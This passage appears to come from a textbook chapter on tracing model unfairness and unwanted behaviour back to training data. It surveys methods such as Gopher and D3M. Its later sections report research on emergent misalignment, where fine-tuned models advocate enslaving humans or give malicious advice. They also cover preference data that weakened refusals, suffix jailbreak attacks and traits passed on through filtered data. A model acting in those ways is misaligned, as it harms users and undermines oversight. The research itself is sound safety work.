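A lender whose model approves 70% of older applicants and 60% of younger ones may want to know which training records are responsible for the gap. The influence scores described so far mostly explain losses or predictions, and this gap may not show in any single prediction. But influence functions can also score each record by its effect on the gap itself.

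### Influence on a fairness measure

Statistical parity compares how often the model makes a favourable decision in each group. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison only among people whose true label is favourable, and predictive parity compares how often the model's favourable decisions are right. Let F(θ) be the gap on a test set according to one of these measures. Replacing the test loss in the influence formula with F gives

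I_F(z) = −∇F(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Removing the training example z changes the gap by about −I_F(z)/n, so an example with a positive score widens a positive gap. In practice F has to use predicted probabilities, because a count of approvals changes only when someone crosses the threshold and its gradient is therefore almost always zero. *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses the same chain rule for statistical parity and equal opportunity but scores the effect of removal, so a negative score in that paper means removing the example makes the model fairer.

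In the earlier four-point example, suppose that every test case in one group has x = 2 and every test case in the other has x = 1. The predictions are 2θ and θ, so the gap is θ, or 0.556. The formula predicts that removing the point (3, 3) would narrow the gap by 0.22, even though its label is correct, and that removing the mislabelled point (2, −2) would widen it by 0.35.

### When the scores of a group don't add up

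Unequal treatment seldom comes from a single record, so measuring the combined influence of all the records from one hospital, annotator or demographic group is more useful. The standard method adds up the records' individual influence scores, but this ignores how removing one record changes the effect of removing the next.

In the four-point example, removing both (2, 2) and (3, 3) changes θ by −1.16, but the sum of their scores predicts only −0.32. The sum underestimates the change because the formula again keeps the curvature fixed, although these two points contribute 13 of its 18 units.

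Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, derive a correction for k identical copies of a training point x:

corrected effect = sum of the scores / (1 − k c xᵀH⁻¹x)

Here c is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the model's score for x, and H is the Hessian of the total loss rather than the average loss. The denominator is the share of the curvature along x that comes from the rest of the data. In the earlier example with ten copies of the wrong point, that share is 14/54, or 0.26. Dividing the predicted change of 0.38 by 0.26 gives 1.48, which is the true change.

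The sum is too small by the largest factor for groups with few similar examples elsewhere in the data, so it may understate the effect of a small, unusual group more than that of a typical one. This can make the ranking of groups wrong, whereas the ranking would still be right if every sum were too small by the same factor. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial datasets in which the sums ranked groups badly or had the wrong sign.

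The sums did much better on real data. Koh and colleagues trained logistic regressions on five datasets, including the hospital records, the Enron emails and MNIST. For each dataset they formed 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Most groups were made up of examples that were similar in some way. The Spearman correlation between the summed scores and the effects of retraining was between 0.89 and 0.99, although the sums were usually smaller than the actual effects. For groups of sentence pairs written by the same crowdworker, the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.86.

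Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, add a term for the way examples in a group affect one another. If p is the share of the training set removed, H_U is the average Hessian over the group and d is the summed estimate divided by 1 − p, the predicted change in the parameters is

d + p/(1 − p) · (H⁻¹H_U − I) d

The second term enlarges the estimate if the group has more curvature than average. For (2, 2) and (3, 3), d is −0.64. The full formula gives −0.93, which is much closer to the true value of −1.16 than the plain sum is.

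In a logistic regression on MNIST, the correction improved the correlation with retraining by more than 55% when half the data was removed. The gain was at least 15% for single-class groups of every size, but slight for small random groups. In a neural network with two hidden layers, the estimates did not correlate significantly with retraining, with or without the correction. The good results for groups therefore apply mainly to linear models.

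Researchers are still working on this problem. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* proposes another correction for interactions within a group. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses clustering to study differences within a group that are lost in the sum. It checks its estimates against the PBRF, the quantity that influence functions estimate well in neural networks.

### Gopher: searching for subsets with short descriptions

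Adding up scores is straightforward when someone already has a group in mind. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, present Gopher, a system that searches for the groups itself. It describes each one with a few simple conditions, such as "female and under 45", and measures its responsibility for a gap:

responsibility = (gap before removal − gap after removal) / gap before removal

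The search works as follows:

1. List every single condition that covers at least a minimum share of the training data, which was 5% in the main experiments.
2. Estimate each subset's responsibility with the second-order formula, which avoids retraining.
3. Merge pairs of descriptions that differ in only one condition. Keep the result if it still covers enough data and has more responsibility than either of the two descriptions it came from. Repeat until no new subsets qualify.
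4. Divide each subset's responsibility by its share of the data and rank the subsets by the result, skipping any that overlap too much with a higher-ranked one.
5. For each subset at the top, look for a single change to all its records that would narrow the gap as much as possible.

Setting a minimum subset size saves a lot of computation, because adding a condition can't make a subset larger. Once a description covers too few records, Gopher can skip every longer description that contains it. On a small credit dataset, Gopher took 1.6 seconds to consider 2,770 candidates with up to three conditions, and about 25 minutes when allowed up to six.

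That dataset, German Credit, describes 1,000 bank customers and labels each as a good or bad credit risk. A logistic regression trained on it favoured people aged 45 or over. The table shows Gopher's top two subsets and the reductions measured by retraining.

| Training records | Share of data | Gap removed by deleting them | Gap removed per 1% of data | Suggested change | Gap removed by the change |
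|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 45 or over | 5% | 55.2% | 11.0% | Make them men under 45 | 42.0% |
| Men aged 45 or over who repaid all credits on time | 6.25% | 35.8% | 5.7% | Make them under 45, with a weaker credit history | 21.6% |

At most 50 women therefore accounted for more than half of the gap. Pradhan and colleagues found that most people in these subsets were labeled "good risk". The model had learned from these records to associate age with reliability, and deleting them weakened that association.

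The suggested changes are useful only for diagnosis, because a bank should not record a 50-year-old woman as a young man. Moving the favourable labels to younger people narrows the gap, which supports the explanation that the link between age and label causes it.

Pradhan and colleagues also tried describing the influential records with a decision tree, as the textbook chapter suggests for tables. They got entirely different trees depending on which of two software libraries trained the logistic regression, and one tree split first on the instalment rate instead of age.

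Gopher was less successful with a neural network trained on Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The second-order formula greatly underestimated the effects of removal, and the top three subsets accounted for only 12%, 11% and 6% of the gap between men and women. Deleting all married people, about 47% of the data, would have removed almost the whole gap. Pradhan and colleagues say this subset's size made it score too low to be listed. But deleting it would have removed about 2% of the gap per 1% of the data, more than any of the three listed subsets achieved. If the result for married people applies to the same network, the underestimates probably also helped keep the subset off the list.

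Pradhan and colleagues got better results in a test with planted faults. They added records designed to make a model less fair while resembling ordinary data. A standard outlier detector found none of these records. When they instead clustered the training data and ranked the clusters by estimated influence, the top two clusters contained almost 70% of the planted records. They describe this as a preliminary experiment.

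### Random forests

Gopher needs gradients, so it can't be used with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree splits the data at thresholds such as "age under 45". Removing a record either leaves a split unchanged or replaces it with a different one, so there is no smooth change to differentiate.

Surve and Pradhan (2024), in *Example-Based Explanations for Random Forests Using Machine Unlearning*, also avoid full retraining, but they use machine unlearning, which updates a trained model as if it had never seen certain records. In DaRE-RF, the type of forest they use, the top splits of each tree are random, so removing a few records rarely affects them. Lower down, the tree stores the statistics used to choose each split. When a record is deleted, the tree updates those statistics and rebuilds only the branches where a different split is now better.

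FairDebugger combines unlearning with a search like Gopher's. For 1,000 random subsets and 1,000 subsets defined by simple conditions, the gap between groups after unlearning was usually close to the gap after full retraining, even for large subsets. Its estimates are therefore more reliable than Gopher's estimates for neural networks.

The explanations are harder to trust. For statistical parity between age groups in German Credit, FairDebugger returned these five subsets:

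| Training records | Share of data | Gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overdrawn account, many dependants | 5.0% | 98% |
| Savings of 100 to 500 marks, skilled employee | 7.1% | 96% |
| Instalment plan with a bank, no other debtors | 12.0% | 93% |
| No checking account, property unknown or none | 5.3% | 91% |
| Renting, woman who is or was married | 10.0% | 90% |

Five quite different subsets can't each be the main source of the same gap. More likely, the gap was easy to remove. The percentages fit a training set of 800 people, which would leave 200 for testing, including about 80 in the younger group. The gap was about 10 percentage points, so approving eight more younger applicants would close it. Deleting 5% of the training data could easily change that many decisions. Surve and Pradhan did not report how much the gap fell after deleting random subsets of the same size, which would have shown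 how unusual these reductions were.

Which training records appear responsible for unequal treatment can also depend on the fairness measure. In the Adult data, one subset of married people in executive jobs accounted for 96% of the gap in equalized odds, which compares groups on both correct and mistaken favourable decisions. For predictive parity, no subset accounted for more than 2.3% of the gap. A team should therefore choose the measure that fits the decision before looking at the subsets.

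### Tracing gender bias in word embeddings to newspaper articles

The same approach can identify the sources of bias in a model that makes no decisions about people. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) asked which documents led embeddings to associate science with men and the arts with women.

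They measured the bias with the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. For a word c, let g(c) be its average cosine similarity to eight male words, such as "he" and "brother", minus its average similarity to eight female words. The test compares eight science words with eight arts words:

bias = (average g of the science words − average g of the arts words) / standard deviation of g over all 16 words

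A positive value means the science words are closer to the male words. The value was 1.14 for GloVe embeddings trained on 20 years of *New York Times* articles.

GloVe learns from a table of how often words occur near each other, and each article adds counts to it. Brunet and colleagues subtracted an article's counts and used an influence function to estimate the new positions of the 32 test words. They treated the model's other parameters as fixed, which split the huge Hessian into a small block for each word and allowed them to score all 1.4 million articles.

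To check the scores, they deleted sets of documents from the *Times* and from a simplified version of Wikipedia, then trained five new embeddings after each deletion. The predicted and measured biases agreed closely, with an r² of at least 0.985. Only two of the 36 random sets changed the bias significantly, about as many as chance would produce, compared with 38 of the 40 sets chosen by influence. This is a strong removal test because it includes random controls and repeated training.

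Deleting the 1,000 most influential *Times* articles, 0.07% of the total, reversed the bias. In Wikipedia, deleting ten documents reduced the bias by 40%, compared with 4% for ten documents chosen by a simpler method based on word counts. When Brunet and colleagues deleted the 10,000 articles that had contributed most to the bias in GloVe, the bias in word2vec, a different kind of embedding, also fell, from 1.35 to 0.11. Accuracy on a standard test of word analogies did not fall significantly.

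WEAT depends on very few words, which makes the reversal less dramatic than it sounds. Many of the most influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists. A few articles can greatly change a rare word's vector, and that word makes up an eighth of its list. Deleting those articles may therefore change the test result more than it changes how the embedding treats men and women in general.

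### Removing examples that hurt the worst-off group

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, aim to improve worst-group accuracy. Their method uses TRAK, the faster substitute for datamodels, to estimate how much each training example helps or hurts the model on each validation case. It then averages these estimates within each group. If τ_g(i) is the average effect of training example i on group g, and ℓ_g is the model's loss on that group, the example's score is

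A(i) = Σ_g exp(ℓ_g) τ_g(i) / Σ_g exp(ℓ_g)

When D3M scores a training example, it gives more weight to the example's effect on groups with a higher loss. Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, which gives them weights of 27% and 73%. An example that helps the first group by 0.5 and hurts the second by 0.3 scores −0.08. D3M removes every example with a negative score and retrains the model, so it would remove this one even though its unweighted effects add up to a benefit.

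The main test used CelebA-Age, a set of celebrity photographs labelled "young" or "old". Jain and colleagues had partly created the imbalance in the data by sampling the photographs so that young women and old men outnumbered old women and young men by four to one. Balancing the four groups by deletion would require removing 30,000 of the 50,000 photographs. D3M removed about 10,000 and raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 75.6%.

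The table gives worst-group accuracy on this and three other datasets. Auto-D3M is a version of D3M that needs no group labels. It looks within each class for validation cases that depend on different training examples than the others do, and treats those cases as a group.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Balancing by deletion | D3M | Auto-D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-Age | 56.7% | 68.5% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
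| CelebA-Blond | 45.9% | 88.3% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 85.5% | 87.2% | 81.0% |
| MultiNLI (text) | 67.2% | 67.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

D3M outperformed balancing by deletion on all four datasets, even though balancing requires group labels for the entire training set and D3M needs them only for the validation set. One other method that uses only validation group labels, retraining just the last layer on balanced validation data, did slightly better than D3M on Waterbirds, at 89.0%. D3M takes far more computation than balancing because Jain and colleagues typically averaged the TRAK scores over 100 trained models.

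Jain and colleagues then examined what D3M was removing. CelebA also records features such as hair colour, so they averaged the scores for each combination of label and feature. The lowest averages included "young" people with grey hair and "old" people with stubble or bushy eyebrows. Many photographs in these groups had labelling errors, such as platinum blond hair recorded as grey, though the researchers did not count them. Deleting all the photographs in the five lowest-scoring combinations raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%. D3M raised it further, but this method gives a reviewer five short descriptions to check instead of 10,000 photographs.

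On ImageNet, where nobody had planted a bias, Auto-D3M separated photographs of tench (a fish) with people in them from those without, and raw cauliflowers from cooked ones. Retraining improved accuracy on the weaker group in all four classes targeted for correction. The estimates of these gains are imprecise because each class had only 50 test images, divided between two groups.

### When the responsible records are correct

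All these methods can trace a gap to records that are neither wrong nor unfair. If the older women in German Credit did repay their loans, their labels are correct. The *Times* articles that most increased the gender bias included obituaries of male astronomers and a report on 60 new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all men. Such articles can increase the bias even when they are accurate.

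The study of group effects by Koh and colleagues also supports the objection. In one dataset, simple rules had labelled sentences about chemicals and diseases, so each rule defined a group of training examples. A rule's influence depended on how many sentences it had labelled, not on how often its labels were right.

In an extreme example from FairDebugger, deleting all records of women (6.5% of the data) from a dataset of New York police stops removed the entire gap between racial groups under all three fairness measures. Surve and Pradhan point out that the model then relied more on legitimate reasons for a search. But this does not show that the women's records were faulty, and a model trained without them could treat women badly. It is also surprising that three different gaps would disappear completely at once, so the result needs checking with full retraining.

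These methods find causes of a gap, but someone still has to judge whether each cause is a fault. Pradhan and colleagues claim only that the subsets they identify may contain errors or reflect historical bias, and they recommend combining Gopher with information about where the data came from. *Groups Don't Move as One* likewise warns against treating influence estimates as definitive evidence about individual examples. Narrowing the search to 5% of the records still makes it much easier to investigate how people collected and labelled them.

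In the Adult data, such an investigation can uncover a real fault. One of the subsets Gopher linked to the gender gap consisted of husbands who worked for the federal government for less than 40 hours a week. Earlier studies had found that the dataset reports household income for married people, and it contains more married men than married women, so men looked better paid than they were. Fixing this requires individual incomes, because deleting the husbands would leave the same error in other married people's records.

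Accurate records can also be unsuitable for training. Gopher's top subsets in the police data contained Black people whom officers had frisked and white people whom they had not. The labels may correctly report what the officers did, but a model that learns from them will repeat any discrimination in those decisions. Checking the labels against the original reports would not reveal this problem. The team would have to train the model to predict something else, such as whether a search found a weapon.

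In other cases the records are fine but the collection is unbalanced, as with the obituaries. Adding articles about women in science would be a better remedy than deleting articles about men. If that is impossible, a team can give some examples less weight, as *IFFair* (2025) does using influence functions. Deletion can also be reasonable when a model's accuracy for the worst-off group matters more than keeping every correct record, as long as the team measures how much accuracy the other groups lose.

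## Finding the training examples behind unwanted behaviour in language models

Mistakes are harder to define for a language model than for a classifier, whose prediction either matches the label or doesn't. A language model writes free text, and most questions have many acceptable answers. Someone who wants to know why a chatbot gives reckless advice first has to decide which answers count as reckless, then turn that judgement into a quantity for computing influence scores.

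The training data are also too large to read. Developers first train a language model to predict text from web pages, books and code (pretraining), then fine-tune it on a smaller set of example conversations. Dolma3, an open pretraining collection, contains about 1.26 billion different documents. Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning set, has 939,343 examples. Reading one example a minute for eight hours a day would take more than five years.

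### Scoring examples against a judged behaviour

An influence function needs an output that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. A judge's rating of a finished answer does not, but the probability that the model gives to that answer does. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, combine the two. They sample ten answers from the model to each of 44 questions, and a second language model rates each answer from 0 (totally misaligned with human values) to 9 (totally aligned). In simplified form, the quantity they trace to the training data is

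φ(θ) = Σ (s − s̄) · log p(answer | question, θ)

where s is the answer's rating and s̄ is the average rating for that question. A training example promotes the bad behaviour if it lowers φ, which happens when it makes badly rated answers more likely or well-rated answers less likely.

Subtracting the average rating cancels any effect that a training example has equally on all the answers. Suppose three answers have ratings of 1, 8 and 9. Their average is 6, so the weights are −5, +2 and +3, which add up to zero. A training example that makes all three answers more likely by the same factor, perhaps because it teaches the model to write fluent English, therefore leaves φ unchanged.

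### Emergent misalignment

Much of this research concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) recounts the 2025 experiment that introduced the term. A model fine-tuned on insecure code advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or financial advice has a similar effect. Harmless versions of the same datasets do not produce comparable behaviour, so the extra training alone is not the cause.

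Tracing unwanted behaviour back to training examples is a hard test for example-based explanations. The training examples and the bad answers can be about entirely different subjects, so a search for similar text may not connect them.

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Before fine-tuning, the judge rated more than 95% of the model's answers to the 44 questions acceptable. Afterwards, about 45% were misaligned, meaning they were rated below 3. The researchers then scored every training example with EK-FAC, removed a fifth of the data and retrained. They trained 12 models for each selection, using four sets of starting parameters and three data orders. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text without using the internals of the model under study.

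| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random examples | Almost no change |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

So some bad examples contribute more than others, but a drop of five points is modest. The 4,720 remaining examples were all bad advice, and training on a random 5% of the dataset (295 examples) made a model slightly more misaligned than training on the full set did. As with repeated wrong labels, removing some examples leaves many others with the same effect.

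The differences between examples were clearer when models were trained on small selections. Paulo and colleagues sorted the dataset by score, cut it into ten equal parts and trained a model on each. The model trained on the most influential tenth had a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than one trained on a random tenth, and the model trained on the least influential tenth had a rate about 20 points lower. The rate also mostly followed the ranking across the parts in between.

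Even the examples with the lowest influence scores were harmful, since models trained only on them still became misaligned. These examples also taught the narrow task of giving bad career advice less well. Training on the least influential fifth lowered the rate of bad career advice from about 95% to just under 80%. Some of the difference in general misbehaviour may therefore come from how strongly each example teaches the model to give bad career advice.

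The researchers used the same questions to score the examples and to test the retrained models. This is a possible objection, but the results barely changed when they used only half of the questions for scoring.

### What the influential examples have in common

The most influential examples tend to be absurd. In one, a paralegal who wants to learn programming is told that the only useful options are outdated languages such as COBOL or a certificate in typewriting. In another, someone returning to work after a three-year break is told to claim they were undercover for an intelligence agency. The least influential examples are often just unhelpful, such as one recommending a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience.

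Paulo and colleagues tested whether blatant wrongness causes the misalignment by having a language model rate each example for wrongness, overconfidence, subtlety and other qualities. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but selecting training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting by influence. An example's length and training loss predicted almost nothing. The researchers say they have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

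In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) looked for the cause in individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. They started with a Llama model that other researchers had misaligned by fine-tuning it on bad medical advice. For each token in the training answers, they measured how much the fine-tuning had raised its log-probability. The top 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the total increase. Medical terms were rare among the highest-scoring tokens, while words that express certainty or play down risk, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "only", were common.

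To test whether these tokens mattered, Masud and Parvez trained smaller models on the same text but left some tokens out of the loss. When they trained on every token, 8.6% of answers were misaligned. The share was 8.0% when they left out a random 40% of tokens and 0.4% when they left out the highest-scoring 40%. A pair of Qwen models showed the same pattern.

This fits the idea that overconfidence matters, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The highest-scoring tokens were also harder to predict, so leaving them out removed more of the training signal than the random control did. In the Qwen models, the confident words scored so high largely because they were rare. Each result also comes from a single training run.

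The influential examples differ between models too. Paulo and colleagues scored the same data with several Qwen and Llama models. On bad car advice, most Spearman correlations between different models' rankings were between 0.3 and 0.6, and on career and educational advice, some were negative. Two training runs of the same model agreed much more closely, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores worked to some extent, but generally less well than using OLMo's own. It is therefore better to compute the scores with the model being fixed, if possible.

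### Looking harmful and being influential

WildGuard was at a disadvantage in the main experiment because every example was bad advice, so Paulo and colleagues repeated it with equal amounts of good and bad advice. WildGuard detected the bad advice with an AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen bad example ranks above a randomly chosen good one) of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the fifth of the examples with the highest EK-FAC scores reduced misalignment at least as much as removing the fifth with the highest WildGuard harm scores, even though about 4% of the examples removed using EK-FAC were good advice.

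WildGuard estimates how likely an example is to be harmful, while EK-FAC estimates how much it pushes the model towards the bad answers. The rankings can differ because a clearly bad example may have little effect on the model's general behaviour.

Choosing the most damaging examples to remove helps when a team can't remove every bad one. If half of the data are bad, even a perfect detector that removes a fifth of the dataset leaves 30 bad examples in every 80 that remain. If the team can remove every bad example, it only needs to detect them.

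Rosser and Lee tested the larger budget in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, then used each of several rankings to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| How they chose the examples | Bad advice removed | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
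| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Changes in the model's activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0.0% |

Activations are the values inside the network as it processes a text, and a probe is a simple classifier trained on them. The judge read each example and removed nearly all the bad advice, which eliminated the misalignment. EK-FAC did little better than chance. Comparing EK-FAC with the activation method also supports Paulo and colleagues' main finding. The activation method removed slightly less of the bad advice than EK-FAC but cut the misalignment rate by far more, so the two methods must have left different bad examples behind.

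For data that look harmful, a judge or a classifier is therefore the sensible first choice. Influence scores are more useful when the damaging examples look harmless. *Follow the Gradient* tested this case with 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. It scored each example by how well its gradient aligned with the gradients of harmful answers on subjects other than programming. The scores separated insecure from secure code with an AUC of 0.865 for a misaligned Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model (0.5 is chance). The gradients therefore showed a link between the insecure code and the harmful answers, but in the Qwen model it was too weak to be much use for filtering.

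### Scoring examples against a concept

The scores described so far depend on particular answers, and an answer contains much more than the behaviour of interest. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that responded to a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon and mentioning identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions linked this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food.

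Concept Influence replaces the answer with a direction in the model's activations. Let a(x) be the activations at one layer for the text x, and let v be a direction that goes with a trait such as "evil". A probe can supply v. The strength of the trait is f(x) = v · a(x), and the influence formula becomes

I_v(z) = −∇f(x_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive score means that giving training example z more weight would strengthen the trait. For the revenge question, the new scores identified themes such as slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, almost all from the half of the training data that the researchers had made harmful.

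The formula still needs a gradient for each training example and an inverse Hessian. Kowal and colleagues show that two much faster methods are rough approximations to it. The projection difference compares the answer y in the training set with the answer y′ that the model would write itself:

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

The vector filter computes only v · a(x, y), leaving out the model's own answer. Suppose the training answer has a value of 3.0 along the "evil" direction and the model's own answer has 2.9. The vector filter gives the example a high score of 3.0, but the projection difference is only 0.1 because the model's own answer is already almost as "evil".

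| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |

The times for the first two methods do not include preparing the inverse Hessian, so the real difference is larger.

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets in which half the examples were bad: extreme opinions, medical advice, insecure code and school mathematics with mistakes. Removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced the "evil" trait more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. The fast methods were competitive when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. They were much less reliable for the mathematics, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely, because wrong sums have little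 resemblance to evil and so the activations on that text contain almost no signal for the filter to measure.

The researchers also used a real fine-tuning set, OpenAssistant Conversations, in which 2% to 3% of the messages are toxic. Training on all the English data raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8. The result is useful for such a fast method, though the starting problem was small. The "evil" score also rose with the amount of training data, so some of the benefit may come from using less data.

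### Documents that match a behaviour without causing it

Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples may strengthen tendencies the model acquired in pretraining. Vetter and colleagues tried to trace emergent misalignment to pretraining. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that each tend to respond to one theme. In four open models, misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to remove a chatbot's restrictions.

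Some of these features control the behaviour. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made up to 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Strengthening random features caused almost no misalignment.

The researchers then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the 23 features that could induce misalignment. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and cynical opinion pieces. These documents seem to be a good explanation of where an "evil" character comes from, so the researchers tested this explanation by fine-tuning on them.

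Training on the documents did not reliably produce emergent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues cleaned up the text, kept its content and tone, and paired each document with a suitable prompt. In the best case, 4.6% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned, but 32% were incoherent. When a language model instead wrote a new prompt and answer inspired by each document, training on the results gave 10.4% misaligned answers and fewer than 10% incoherent ones. Training on answers inspired by random documents gave only 4.0% misaligned answers, so the subject matter of the documents had an effect. But the subject matter was not enough without the question-and-answer format or a language model's phrasing, and the experiment can't separate the effects of those two.

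Ranking by activation is closer to a nearest-neighbour search than to an influence score, because it finds text that the model represents similarly. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not establish what taught the model these features. The failed fine-tuning does not rule out the documents as a cause, since a document could shape a feature during pretraining and have little effect during fine-tuning. The pretraining data of the four models are secret, so the researchers searched a public collection that probably resembles them. Testing this directly would require adding or removing such documents before pretraining, which was beyond their budget.

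### Faults that nobody planted

Researchers added the bad examples to all the mixed datasets above. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced a fault that arose naturally in OLMo 2 7B. The model refused certain harmful requests until its developers trained it on pairs of answers, one marked as accepted and one as rejected. Afterwards, it still refused the requests on their own but often complied when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

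The method scores each training pair by comparing two differences in activations. The first is the average difference between the new, harmful answers and the earlier refusals. The second is the difference between the pair's accepted and rejected answers. The score is the cosine similarity of the two, so a pair ranks high if preferring its accepted answer would move the model in the same direction as the change in behaviour.

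In the highest-ranking pairs, the accepted answer complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected one refused. Xiao and Aranguri tried three remedies and retrained after each:

- Deleting the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%, with no loss on tests of mathematics and instruction following.
- Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in the top pairs reduced them by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics.
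- Deleting the data from four of the 20 language models that had generated the answers reduced them by 84%.

The method did better than both a language-model judge and a gradient-based score when the researchers deleted the most pairs, but worse than both when they deleted the fewest. Computing for the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $500 for the judge and $320 for the gradient-based score, although these figures leave out the work of building the probe.

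The result resembles correcting wrong labels in a classifier's training data, but some of these labels are matters of taste. In one high-ranking pair, a poem mocking a public figure's looks is preferred to a refusal. In a pair at the other end of the ranking, the preferred response is a refusal to write a sarcastic review of a children's programme. Developers could reasonably disagree about both. The labels reflect conflicting ideas about when to refuse, and a team would have to settle on a policy before it could say which ones are wrong.

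*Follow the Gradient* searched for examples that weaken a model's safety without looking harmful. It removed the fifth of the Tulu 3 training data whose gradients aligned most closely with those of 43,469 unsafe answers. It then tested models with an attack that adds a string of characters to a harmful request to make the model comply. The attack succeeded against a small Qwen model 47.7% of the time after training on all of Tulu 3 and 37% of the time after training on the filtered data. When the fifth that a judge considered least safe was removed instead, the attack succeeded 47.3% of the time. The filtering also lowered the attack's success rate against Llama and Olmo models by seven or eight percentage points, although the alignment scores came from a Qwen model. This transfer between models is more encouraging than the weak agreement found for bad advice.

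The removed examples are hard to interpret. They included more failed attempts to run code, simple programming tasks and arithmetic word problems than the rest. The paper suggests that very direct answers may teach a model to comply at once. This could be tested by deleting one of these kinds of example and measuring the change.

### Traits that no single example displays

Rosser and Lee expected filtering to work on ordinary habits too. They fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviours that appeared or grew stronger, including bold type, arguing both sides of a question and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour they ranked the examples with EK-FAC, a probe, activations and a language-model judge. They then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained.

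Filtering clearly reduced only one behaviour, refusing harmful requests. For most of the others, no method did better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings", yet deleting 2,500 examples did not make the model combine the two less often. Removing the bold markers from every training answer did not reduce bold type either. Filtering with one probe seemed to reduce references to ethical theories, but the retrained model had barely learned to act as an assistant.

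Rosser and Lee suspect that fine-tuning mostly brings out an assistant character that the model already had. Training only on coding problems also produced most of the behaviours, which supports this idea. Refusal was again the exception, and appeared only after the researchers added the examples that their methods had linked to it. The explanation is plausible because the model had already seen similar conversations in an earlier stage of training. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a version that had skipped that stage. These were small training runs on a sample of the data, so full-scale training might give different results.

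*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* raises the same problem for Google's Gemini models. ("SFT" is supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers.) *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* considers several reasons why a "hereditary" trait might survive filtering:

- The training examples may not cover the situations in which the trait appears, so the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining.
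- Some prompts may make the model generalise strangely even if the answers to them are perfect.
- Pretraining may have fixed the trait so firmly that any fine-tuning data would lead to it.

One way to test the last explanation is to train on answers from an entirely different model, which would produce the same trait if the explanation is correct. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* describes a simple experiment for studying how models inherit traits, which trains a student model on answers from a teacher model with a known trait. One such teacher is Gemma 3 27B, which often expresses negative emotion.

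Sometimes the trait leaves no readable sign in the data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes experiments on what it calls subliminal learning. A teacher model with a trait generates number sequences, code or mathematical reasoning, and the researchers filter out every explicit reference to it. A student model trained on the filtered data still acquires the trait when it starts as a copy of the same original model as the teacher. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) gives the example of a preference for owls.

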